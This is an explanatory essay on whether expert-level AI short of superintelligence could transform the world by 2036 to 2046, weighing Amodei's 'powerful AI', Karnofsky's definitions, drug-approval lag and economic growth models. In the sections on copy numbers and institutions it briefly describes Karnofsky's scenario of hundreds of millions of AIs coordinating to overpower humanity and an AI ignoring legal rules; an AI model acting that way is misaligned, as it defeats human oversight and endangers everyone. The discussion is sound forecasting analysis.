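# Could AI short of superintelligence transform the world within 10 to 20 years?

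## What powerful AI means and what would count as transforming the world

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as farming or industry once did. Many writers on the subject have in mind a superintelligence, a machine far beyond the best human minds in nearly everything. Some forecasters and heads of AI companies expect that much change from less capable AI systems that work on their own at the level of top human experts and run in very large numbers. Whether this could happen within 10 to 20 years (by 2036 to 2046) depends on when such systems appear and how long the world then takes to change. People who disagree about the answer are often using the same term to predict different things.

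### The six properties of powerful AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a company that develops AI models and sells access to them, calls such a system powerful AI. He dislikes the older term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction. In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do, gave powerful AI six properties:

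1. **Intelligence.** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
2. **Interfaces.** It has everything that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
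3. **Autonomy.** Given a task of hours, days or weeks, it goes away and does the task, and comes back with questions when it needs to, as a good employee would.
4. **No body.** It lives on computers, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through them, and in theory could design its own.
5. **Number and speed.** The computers that trained it can run millions of copies. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, unless slower software or the physical world holds it up.
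6. **Division of labour.** The copies can work on unrelated tasks, or together as people do, perhaps with extra training for particular jobs.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the list but uses it to describe dangers instead of benefits. Fortune (2026) presented the essay chiefly as a warning to American policymakers about national security.

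Powerful AI is an agent because it carries out long tasks alone. An agent is a system that works towards a goal through many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Powerful AI does not need goals of its own, since people can give it tasks.

Much of the idea's force comes from its scale. A million copies working day and night at ten times human speed would supply as many hours of work as about 42 million people working 40 hours a week. This figure is only illustrative, and it assumes the copies never have to wait for anything slower. In his 2026 essay, Amodei imagines 50 million geniuses with a tenfold speed advantage over humans. He based the speed figure on the systems of 2024, which could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20.

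Amodei's six conditions include no limit on cost and no minimum success rate. A system that met all six would still qualify if it cost ten times as much as a human expert. The phrase "goes off and does those tasks" would fit a system that correctly finishes half of its week-long tasks as well as one that finishes 99 in 100, though the second would be far more useful.

### Neighbouring terms

Amodei defined powerful AI by what it can do. The best-known alternative goes by what AI does to the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, under which any one of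 these is enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

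The first two conditions are tests of ability. Karnofsky thought AI that passed them would probably have the effect too, but he added that neither version of the definition strictly implies the other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI then in use and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One measured change by "economically useful work" without specifying which work counted.

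Other terms come from surveys and forecasting models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects the main ones. Language models largely drafted this report from the research organisation RAND, and its human authors checked it. The term closest to powerful AI is "top human-expert dominating AI", which matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers on the risk of losing control over AI often use a different standard, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It covers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as research, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well how gaining or keeping power would affect those plans.

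| Term | Meaning | Ability or effect? | Does it require agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Beats top experts in most fields, works alone for up to weeks, runs in millions of fast copies | Ability | Yes |
| AGI (Sarma and colleagues) | Does most economically valuable work at or above human level | Ability | Not in the definition, though many jobs call for it |
| High-level machine intelligence | Carries out most professions at least as well as a typical human; in some surveys, beats humans at every task | Ability | Not in the definition |
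| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Ability, at a price | Not in the definition, though many occupations call for it |
| Top human-expert dominating AI | Matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Ability | Not by name, but it must adapt to new situations and learn new skills |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effect; the detailed version adds tests of ability | No |
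| Carlsmith's systems | Advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness | Ability | Yes, it is the core of the idea |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest | Ability | No |

Small differences in wording matter a lot. High-level machine intelligence has been defined both as AI that can carry out "most professions, as well as a typical human" and as AI that can do "every task, better than humans", which is a much higher bar. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence. That is odd, because a machine that beats people at every task could presumably also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring deployment in the economy as well as capability. But the survey question was about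 when machines could do the work, so most of the gap looks like an effect of phrasing.

AI could also transform the world without having the general ability of powerful AI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and speeds up science enormously while remaining poor at most other things. Powerful AI could also exist without transforming the world, if a company had a country of geniuses in its data centre but the world outside had barely changed because nobody had yet put it to use.

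### Where "not superintelligent" ends

The lower edge of powerful AI is fairly clear: better than the best experts, in most fields. The upper edge is a mess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Karnofsky quotes, requires an AI to "greatly" exceed human performance. An AI biologist only somewhat better than any living biologist does not meet that standard, so one copy of Amodei's system does not qualify. Google DeepMind grades AI on a different scale, which is described by Convergence Analysis, a research group that plans for AI scenarios. A "competent" system at level 2 beats at least half of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" at level 4 beats 99 in 100, and a "superhuman" system at level 5 outperforms everyone. Amodei's description, applied field by field, puts powerful AI at level 5 in most fields. Level 5 is the highest level, so the scale does not distinguish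 an AI slightly better than the best human from one that is unimaginably better.

Amodei has not set a consistent upper limit on how capable powerful AI would be. In 2024 he described each copy as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". His 2026 essay repeats those words, but a few paragraphs later it describes the 50 million inhabitants of the imagined country as all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". Being much more capable than these people at everything is close to what Bostrom meant by superintelligence.

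Whatever one says about a single copy, Amodei's country as a whole would exceed any human organisation. No government, company or university has ever had millions of members who each work at the level of a Nobel laureate, share the same training and think at ten times the usual speed. Bostrom counted a mind of human quality on much faster hardware as one form of superintelligence, and a large enough, well enough coordinated group of lesser minds as another. Amodei's country might qualify on both grounds under this broader usage.

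From here on, "not superintelligent" means that no single copy of an AI greatly exceeds the best humans across virtually all domains, however much the copies can achieve through their number and speed. This definition is the most useful because it lets us ask how much could be done with more expert labour of roughly the kind that already exists. A stricter definition that applied the limit to all the copies together would exclude most of what Amodei describes and leave little to discuss.

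A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubted that AI would stay powerful but short of superintelligence for long. The commenter wrote that Amodei seems to assume 5 to 10 years of AIs "a bit smarter than the smartest humans" and gives no argument for why progress would stop there. Amodei does address this in a footnote. He thinks powerful AI will probably help build still more powerful AI, but that extra intelligence will matter less and less as other things, such as the time experiments take, become the limit. People may still build smarter systems even if the added intelligence has smaller effects, so the period before superintelligence could turn out to be short.

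### What "transform" could mean in numbers

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is hard to check. At least three versions of it are possible to measure, at least roughly.

**Explosive growth** means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, against roughly 3% today. At 3% the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in under three. Ten years at the higher rate would make the economy almost 14 times as large. This threshold matches the tenfold acceleration that Sarma and colleagues give as a common working definition of transformative AI. Explosive growth would be far faster than growth in the industrial revolution, when Britain's economy grew by a few per cent a year at best, but it would resemble that period in being a jump from one growth rate to another.

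Amodei's own expectations fall short of this bar. In a 2024 essay, he called 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario", with 10 percentage points coming from better economic decisions made with AI and 10 from the spread of new technology. His precedent was East Asia, where several economies sustained about 10% growth in the late twentieth century. In 2026 he cited the essay as suggesting that sustained growth of 10 to 20% may be possible, but he no longer limited the claim to poorer countries.

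**Compressed science** means doing decades of research in a few years. Amodei guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, since some experiments depend on the results of others and processes in living cells take time. Scientific progress has no unit, so he describes outcomes instead: cuts of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Some of these would be hard to verify, and he concedes that a treatment that doubled the human lifespan might exist within the 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing yet that it worked.

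**Automation of most paid work** is Karnofsky's wage test, which usefully specifies that AI must be able to do work accounting for over half of total wages, at about what people cost. Well-paid office work makes up a larger share of the world's wages than of its jobs, so AI that could do only computer work might reach half of wages without reaching half of jobs. Automating most tasks would not necessarily put most people out of work. Amodei expects that as long as AI does only 90% of a job better, people will specialise in the remaining 10% and stay employed, at least for a while.

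A yes to one of these does not imply a yes to the others. Suppose that over ten years AI takes over half of all work at negligible cost, that the economy needs the automated and human tasks in fixed proportions, and that displaced workers are just as productive in the jobs that remain. Output then doubles, because twice as many people do the work that still needs people. That is growth of about 7% a year, which would be astonishing but far below 30%. More generous assumptions give faster growth, and choosing between them is a matter for growth models.

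Science can speed up without economic growth speeding up too. A malaria vaccine that people need only once would save a great many lives but might barely raise world output. Amodei says he is less confident about growth than about invention, because economies depend more on human institutions. Explosive growth could also happen without AI doing most of today's jobs, if production of chips, power plants and robots grew fast enough to raise total output. And AI could transform the world without meeting any of the three tests. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and make its own rule extremely stable. Karnofsky included surveillance and weapons in his definition for a similar reason.

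### Arrival and lag

All of these measures also depend on when one looks. Arrival is the date at which powerful AI exists. Lag is the time from then until the world is transformed, in whichever sense one has chosen. Sarma and colleagues divide the same stretch of time into three stages:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
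- **Deployment:** people have built the ability into widely used products and ways of working, but broad effects have yet to appear.
- **Societal transformation:** AI begins to have measurable effects at significant scale on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

Their last stage marks the onset of transformation, so a demanding test such as explosive growth could come some years later still.

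AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. In RAND's example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

The standard precedent for how long the lag could last is discouraging, since American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing as a whole. Sarma and colleagues see limits to the comparison. Software reaches users through the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment. Convergence Analysis goes further, arguing that if transformative AI comes as autonomous agents, "adoption" may be the wrong way to think about it, since the pace would depend on what the agents can do and what they are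 trying to do. That seems right for agents that act without permission, but other agents would still need institutions such as hospitals and tax offices to let them in. Companies and governments may also withhold a system for legal or strategic reasons, so a capability can exist for some time before outsiders can use it.

Amodei predicts "50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years," counting from the day powerful AI exists, not from 2024, when he wrote the essay. He mostly set aside the question of when that day will come. When he included the wait for powerful AI, under what he called an aggressive timeline, he got 7 to 12 years from the time of writing, or about 2031 to 2036.

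The outcome may also be settled before most people feel its effects. Open Philanthropy compares this to the industrial revolution, whose eventual effect may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. An observer in 1810 with good statistics would have seen little of what was coming. For anyone who wants to influence the outcome, when it is settled could matter more than when its effects are fully felt.

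If powerful AI arrives in 2028 and the lag is 5 to 10 years, the transformation comes between 2033 and 2038. That is within 20 years of 2026, and within 10 if the lag is at most eight years. With the same lag, powerful AI that arrives in 2045 would exist before the 20-year limit of 2046, but the transformation would not come until 2050 to 2055. To meet the 2046 limit, powerful AI has to arrive by 2041 if the lag is 5 years and by 2036 if it is 10. If the lag were the 20 to 40 years that electrification took, even arrival in 2028 would be too late, because the transformation would come between 2048 and 2068.

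## Arguments over whether superintelligence is needed

Amodei's lag of 5 to 10 years requires a great many copies of an AI system as good as the best people, and enough useful work for them to do, but it doesn't require a system far beyond human ability.

### Many copies, working fast

Training a model, the stage in which it acquires its abilities, takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just finished training therefore has enough hardware to run a very large number of copies at once. Amodei bases his estimate of millions of copies on this reasoning, and it matches forecasts of the computer clusters that companies would have by about 2027.

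Larger models tend to run more slowly, which could reduce the copies' speed advantage over people, but Amodei says that faster chips have roughly offset this so far. Once developers train a skill into a model, every copy has it, without the years each new chemist spends learning what older chemists already know. But anything a copy learns while working stays with that copy unless somebody passes it on.

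One million copies of an AI working at ten times human speed do the work of 10 million people, or about 42 million if the copies work day and night.

The world has about 12 million researchers. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives UNESCO's figure of 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, when the world's population was about 8.1 billion. UNESCO counts full-time equivalents, so a lecturer who spends half the working week on research counts as half a researcher (Our World in Data, 2025). The two figures are comparable because the 10 million also measures working time. The count is approximate. An earlier UNESCO total was 8.8 million for 2018 (Science Business, 2021), and growth of 4.4% a year, the rate in the UN report, would have brought that to only about 11 million by 2023.

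One company's computers could nearly double the world's research labour, or more than quadruple it if their longer working hours are counted. Growing at 4.4% a year, the human research workforce would need about 14 years to add the 10 million researchers in the first case and about 35 years to add the 42 million in the second.

This comparison assumes that all the copies do research, though their owner might earn more by selling their time for other work. It also treats each copy as an average researcher, which is cautious, since Amodei's definition makes it better than the best researchers. Other assumptions favor the AI. The copies come with computers but not the laboratories, instruments and technicians that human researchers have. People with different training and hunches try different things, but copies of one model might all have the same ideas. Extra workers also help only where the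 work can be split up.

An AI that works ten times as fast as a person would speed up even work that can't be divided among many copies. A line of thought that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours would take one copy about 200 hours, or a little over eight days, provided it never had to wait for a result.

### Karnofsky's two versions

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It might be a single system or a collection in which some systems write papers, others check them for errors, and "manager" systems assign the work. Karnofsky thought PASTA could be narrower than AGI and still make this the most important century in history.

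Karnofsky's reason is that too few minds are working on innovation. More people have more ideas, and some of those ideas make it possible to support more people, but the human population grows slowly. AI that can do every step of research can also find cheaper ways to run more copies of itself, and those copies have more ideas. The AI of 2021 could not start this loop because people still had to do part of the work. Karnofsky thought PASTA might go on to redesign itself into something far more intelligent, but his argument did not depend on that. He thought systems only as good as people at making more such systems could be enough for explosive progress.

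The words "essentially all" matter a lot, because if people still have to do 5% of the research, that 5% becomes a bottleneck, a problem that economists treat formally in growth models. Karnofsky's definition also does not specify how much PASTA would speed up research. A few systems that did everything a human laboratory does, at the same pace and cost, would meet the definition but change very little.

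Karnofsky made a starker argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, where he asked whether AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if they all worked together. He assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, and took his computing costs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. On those figures, the hardware that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought the copies could quickly grow to billions by earning money to rent more hardware and finding ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

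In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky calls the arrival of hundreds of millions of expert AIs a "population explosion". The argument applies equally to AIs that do as people ask. If hundreds of millions of hostile experts could defeat everyone, the same number of helpful ones could presumably do a great deal of good.

Karnofsky's estimate of the number of AI copies is perhaps a hundred times the one in Amodei's 2024 essay. Part of the gap comes from when they expect powerful AI to arrive, since Karnofsky notes that a later arrival would make his numbers larger, and Amodei had 2027 in mind. The argument based on the number of copies is therefore weakest if powerful AI arrives soon, although a few million copies would still be a lot.

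### What more intelligence can buy

We can't tell how much workers would get done just by counting them. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence.

He rejects the idea that a country of geniuses would transform the world within days, because it would still have to build hardware and run experiments. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. His list of what might hold it back has five entries:

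| Limit | Amodei's example | How AI might get round it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones | Methods that learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them | Building a bigger particle accelerator faster |
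| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system small errors compound, so vastly more computing power predicts only slightly further ahead | He suggests no way round chaos itself |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, habits and governments; nuclear power and supersonic flight worked but had less impact than they might have | Better-run trials, or science that makes some trials unnecessary |
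| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum of energy per erased bit | None |

Amodei expects these limits to restrict AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them, though some will never go away. He thinks the main question is how quickly the restrictions will ease.

This way of thinking explains why superintelligence might add little. When research depends on waiting for cells to grow, a superintelligence would have to wait as long as a human expert. But the same delay would slow expert-level AI. For Amodei to be right both that expert-level AI could transform the world and that superintelligence would add little, the returns to intelligence have to stay high up to the level of millions of top experts and fall off somewhere above that. There is no general reason to expect the drop there, so he has to make the case field by field. He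 does so most fully for biology, where he used to work.

### How 50 to 100 years of biology could fit into 5 to 10

Amodei argues that powerful AI would act as a virtual biologist. It would choose experiments, invent new ways to measure things, and direct laboratory robots or human staff much as a professor directs graduate students. He thinks sceptical biologists overlook this role when they object, as they often do, that AI can analyse their data better but cannot give them better data.

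He estimates that biology produces perhaps one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring living things or for changing them precisely, and that together these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogram them to attack a disease.

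Amodei thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects have often been small and overlooked, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.

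Amodei adds that most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He guesses that enough AI talent could raise the rate at least tenfold, to about ten a year. That would make 50 to 100 major discoveries in 5 to 10 years, as many as people would otherwise have made in 50 to 100 years. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, because researchers could run far more experiments in parallel, though no single experiment would finish sooner.

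The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they are estimates by one former biologist, Amodei, who offers no count of discoveries to support them. The evidence about talent is also weaker than it looks, because someone who has made one great discovery usually gets better funding, equipment and students, which would help with the next one even if the first was luck. Amodei himself says that some discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, came late because other scientists would not support promising work, a problem that more geniuses would not obviously fix.

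The estimate also depends on the phrase "more than half". If major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and speed up tenfold, while the other half continues at today's pace, biology as a whole moves 5.5 times as fast, and 5 to 10 years produce roughly 28 to 55 years of progress. Amodei gets the full tenfold speedup by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries.

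Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades, according to Amodei. Another 100 years at that rate would cut them by about 87%. The cut of 95% or more that he thinks possible would take almost 150 years, so his forecast for cancer requires more than the century of progress he wants to compress.

### Seven to eight years in the pipeline

A discovery does not help patients until someone turns it into a treatment and regulators approve it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. In 2024 he had assumed a delay of about one year per drug, using the mRNA COVID vaccines as his model. Those vaccines won approval in nine months, but this was during a pandemic, when governments urgently wanted a vaccine and infections were common enough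 for trials to produce results quickly.

If a drug candidate takes 7 to 8 years to reach patients, even one that AI designed on its first day would miss a five-year deadline. In a ten-year window, only candidates from the first two or three years would reach patients. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 and makes its discoveries over the next 5 to 10 years, the first treatments would come out in 2035 or 2036 and the last between 2040 and 2046, even if each discovery yields a drug candidate immediately. That schedule just about fits within 20 years of 2026, but most of it falls outside the first 10.

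Failed attempts add more time. Amodei's 2024 forecast allows for "a few tries" at a treatment. Three tries in a row would take three years if each lasted one year, but 21 to 24 years if each lasted seven to eight years, the pace he described in 2026.

He has a reasonable answer to part of this, which is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. An average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting such a small benefit and weighing it against the side effects takes a very large study. In a simple trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Highly effective drugs can also qualify for accelerated approval.

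Smaller trials don't help much when the outcome takes years to appear, and ageing is the worst case. Ageing researchers would need surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as a blood marker, that reliably predict how patients will do later. Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept surrogate endpoints, AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and existing data in place of some control groups. Without reform, he writes, AI will "jam or overload" the system. If so, even 7 to 8 years may be optimistic, since that figure is based on today's flow of drugs.

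AI could therefore produce decades' worth of biological knowledge in 5 to 10 years, but most of the benefit might not reach patients in that time. For the treatments to arrive in the same period, regulators would have to work several times faster than they do now.

### Cowen's objection: institutions bind harder

The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he sees obstacles of this kind as more binding than Amodei does. He cites human imperfections and current institutional and legal constraints in a two-sentence comment in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes.

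Amodei and Cowen both accept that these constraints exist, and Cowen gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree. Amodei gives two replies in his 2024 essay: intelligence can help reform institutions over time, and medicine has an unusually good record of adoption, since approved drugs generally do get used.

Amodei's 2026 essay is closer to Cowen's view. It compares political institutions to Treebeard from *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, Amodei writes, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses. Cowen's argument seems the stronger one wherever change needs official permission. It is weaker for software, mathematics and other work that people can do and use without asking anyone.

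None of this makes superintelligence more necessary, because a superintelligence that obeyed the law would have to wait for the same trials and votes. It might be better at persuading legislators to change the rules, but millions of expert-level AIs could try that too. An AI that ignored the rules could move faster, but Amodei treats that possibility as a danger, separate from the benefits he forecasts.

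### Would AI stay at expert level for long?

Other critics think Amodei expects too little. In their view, AI might pass through expert level so quickly that copies of an expert-level system would have no time to change much before something smarter replaced them.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argues that progress "won't stop at human-level". He estimates that better algorithms have been making AI about three times as efficient each year, a rate that compounds to about 100,000 times over a decade. He thinks hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could make a decade of algorithmic progress in one year, quickly taking AI from human level to vastly superhuman.

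This is the argument from numbers applied to AI research instead of biology. If a million tireless experts could speed up medicine, they could surely speed up AI research, where most experiments run on computers and don't require waiting for cells to grow. The experiments still need chips and time, but AI research seems to be the field that suits the argument best, so anyone who accepts the argument for biology needs a reason to reject it here.

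In the footnote mentioned earlier, Amodei accepts that AI will continue to get smarter quickly, but argues that other limits will reduce the effect outside AI. He gives no reason to think that the expert-level stage will last, and claims only that its end would matter less than his critics believe.

That reply depends on how firm his five limits are. Some would hold for any mind, but Amodei also expects AI to find ways around most of them, and smarter AI would presumably find more ways, sooner. And if, as his evidence from biology suggests, a handful of exceptional people make most of the big discoveries, a mind better than all of them might well make more. These points don't weaken his claim that expert-level AI could achieve a great deal, but they make it harder to believe that superintelligence would add little.

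Some of his restraint reflects how much change he thinks people can cope with. In another footnote, he writes that the pace he describes is probably close to the most society can absorb without extreme turbulence. That limit is a good reason to want slower change, but it is only weak evidence that change will be slower.

If Aschenbrenner is right, AI could easily transform the world by 2046, but superintelligence would cause most of the change. Expert-level AI would matter mainly because it would do the work of building superintelligence.

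### Which transformation comes first

Even if the stage of expert-level AI is short, weaker systems might cause years of upheaval before it. In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what order the big changes might come in and sketches three hypothetical paths.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives in a world much like today's. AI short of superintelligence doesn't transform the world in this scenario, because AI stays at expert level too briefly for most people to use it.

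In the "turbocharged economy" scenario, AI takes on increasingly ambitious tasks in one sector after another, and people learn by trial and error how to manage agents of roughly human ability. Some people become enormously rich, while large numbers lose their jobs. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people, and an intelligence explosion begins only later. This scenario requires less capable AI than Amodei's "powerful AI", which would need human researchers for little besides physical work.

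In the third path, "epistemics first", AI starts by changing how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works mostly in the background, as part of the systems they already use. Forethought thinks the eventual change could be comparable to literacy, computers or liberal democracy. It could go badly if the systems mislead people, and even if it goes well, it might not show up in growth figures for a long time.

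Forethought finds the case for the silent path weak, because today's systems already seem close to ones that could bring about important changes, and technologies rarely improve in one great leap. The newsletter edition of the article, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, adds that self-improvement may be more gradual than some stories suggest. It also notes that people can take up new tools quickly. About a billion people were using chatbots every week some three years after ChatGPT's launch, and smartphones went from a niche product to a very common one in less than a decade. Some tools need few direct users to have wide effects. If journalists consult automated forecasts, for example, their readers benefit without using the software themselves.

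These are good reasons to expect AI to have visible effects before superintelligence, but weaker reasons to expect effects as large as the industrial revolution's, because a billion people can use a chatbot every week without their economies growing any faster. Forethought does not put probabilities on its paths, and it is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be.

People may also be able to influence the order. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous because people would face superintelligence without the help that earlier AI could have given them. It suggests investing early in forecasting and coordination tools and speeding up their adoption, so that they are in use before superintelligence arrives.

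## What models of economic growth predict

Karnofsky's loop, in which AI systems earn the money to run more AI systems, is similar to one in the mathematics of economic growth. Economists have included AI in their growth models for years, and their results vary widely. Some models give growth of more than 30% a year, while one well-known estimate gives a productivity gain of less than 1% over a decade. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI can do and how much the economy depends on the work it can't do.

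### Why replacing labour could make growth explode

An economy produces things with labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). It can turn some of its output into more machines, but not into more workers. As the number of machines per worker rises, each new machine adds less output. Growth then depends on new ideas, and a limited number of people are looking for them.

If AI can do the work, firms can buy labour in the same way as they buy machines:

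1. Firms spend part of their output on chips and electricity to run more AI workers.
2. The AI workers, given machines to work with, produce more output.
3. Some of them do research, and their ideas make every worker and machine more productive.
4. The extra output pays for still more AI workers.

Without new ideas, doubling both workers and machines doubles output, so output grows at a steady rate, though possibly a high one. Research makes growth speed up. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate from American data that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. On that estimate, doubling workers, machines and research effort eventually multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, so each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before.

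The loop can continue even if land or energy runs short. Doubling everything money can buy would then less than double output, but growth would still accelerate as long as output rose by more than about 60%, because better ideas would make up the difference. In the equations, output reaches infinity on a definite date, which is impossible, so the sensible reading is that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

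In an influential 2018 model, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation. They found that, under certain conditions, growth could explode if AI took over research. But growth could also stay modest even with nearly everything automated, if the few remaining tasks were essential.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy linked the loop to historical growth. Growth sped up for thousands of years as the population grew, until around 1900, when richer societies stopped having more children. AI workers could make growth speed up again. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, if sufficiently advanced AI exists.

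### What an AI worker can cost

Growth could become explosive even if AI produced no new ideas, provided that AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that the human brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and estimate that this much computing would cost about $15,000 per AI worker at 2023 hardware prices. In their model, growth passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At a savings rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000, roughly the same as the estimated cost.

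The estimate is therefore at the threshold, and small changes move it to either side. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, which is also plausible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. If AI workers and machines lose around 30% of their value each year, the economy has to save about 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, a rate that reduces it to a sixteenth after a decade.

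None of this includes robots. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000 when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote. An AI worker that needed one would cost nearly eight times the $15,000 limit. Office work needs no robots, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. But the loop depends on new chip factories and power stations, and if people have to build them, the number of builders limits how fast the AI workforce can grow.

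### Objections, and a century to overcome them

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth by itself. Limits on energy and land, for example, leave room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold. Sunlight brings the Earth about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. A hundredfold increase over 20 years is about 26% a year, close to the threshold for explosive growth.

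An economy with room to grow may still not grow quickly. China grew about 10% a year for long stretches and about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require about 30%, twice China's best rate, year after year across the whole world. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is plausible because AI would help with the building.

On regulation, they point to Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers between the 1780s and the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers defeated the bans. This is decent evidence that countries can't easily keep a valuable technology from one another, but weaker evidence on whether they can slow its use at home, as drug regulators routinely do with new medicines.

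*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which summarizes an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, draws a more general reason for doubt from history. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics, the car and the internet. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth has stayed about the same. Perhaps each of these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same.

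Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those technologies could replace workers in general. Labour is the one major input that an economy can't expand by investing, so a technology that changed this would differ in kind from earlier ones. The lesson from history therefore applies much more to AI that helps workers than to AI that replaces them.

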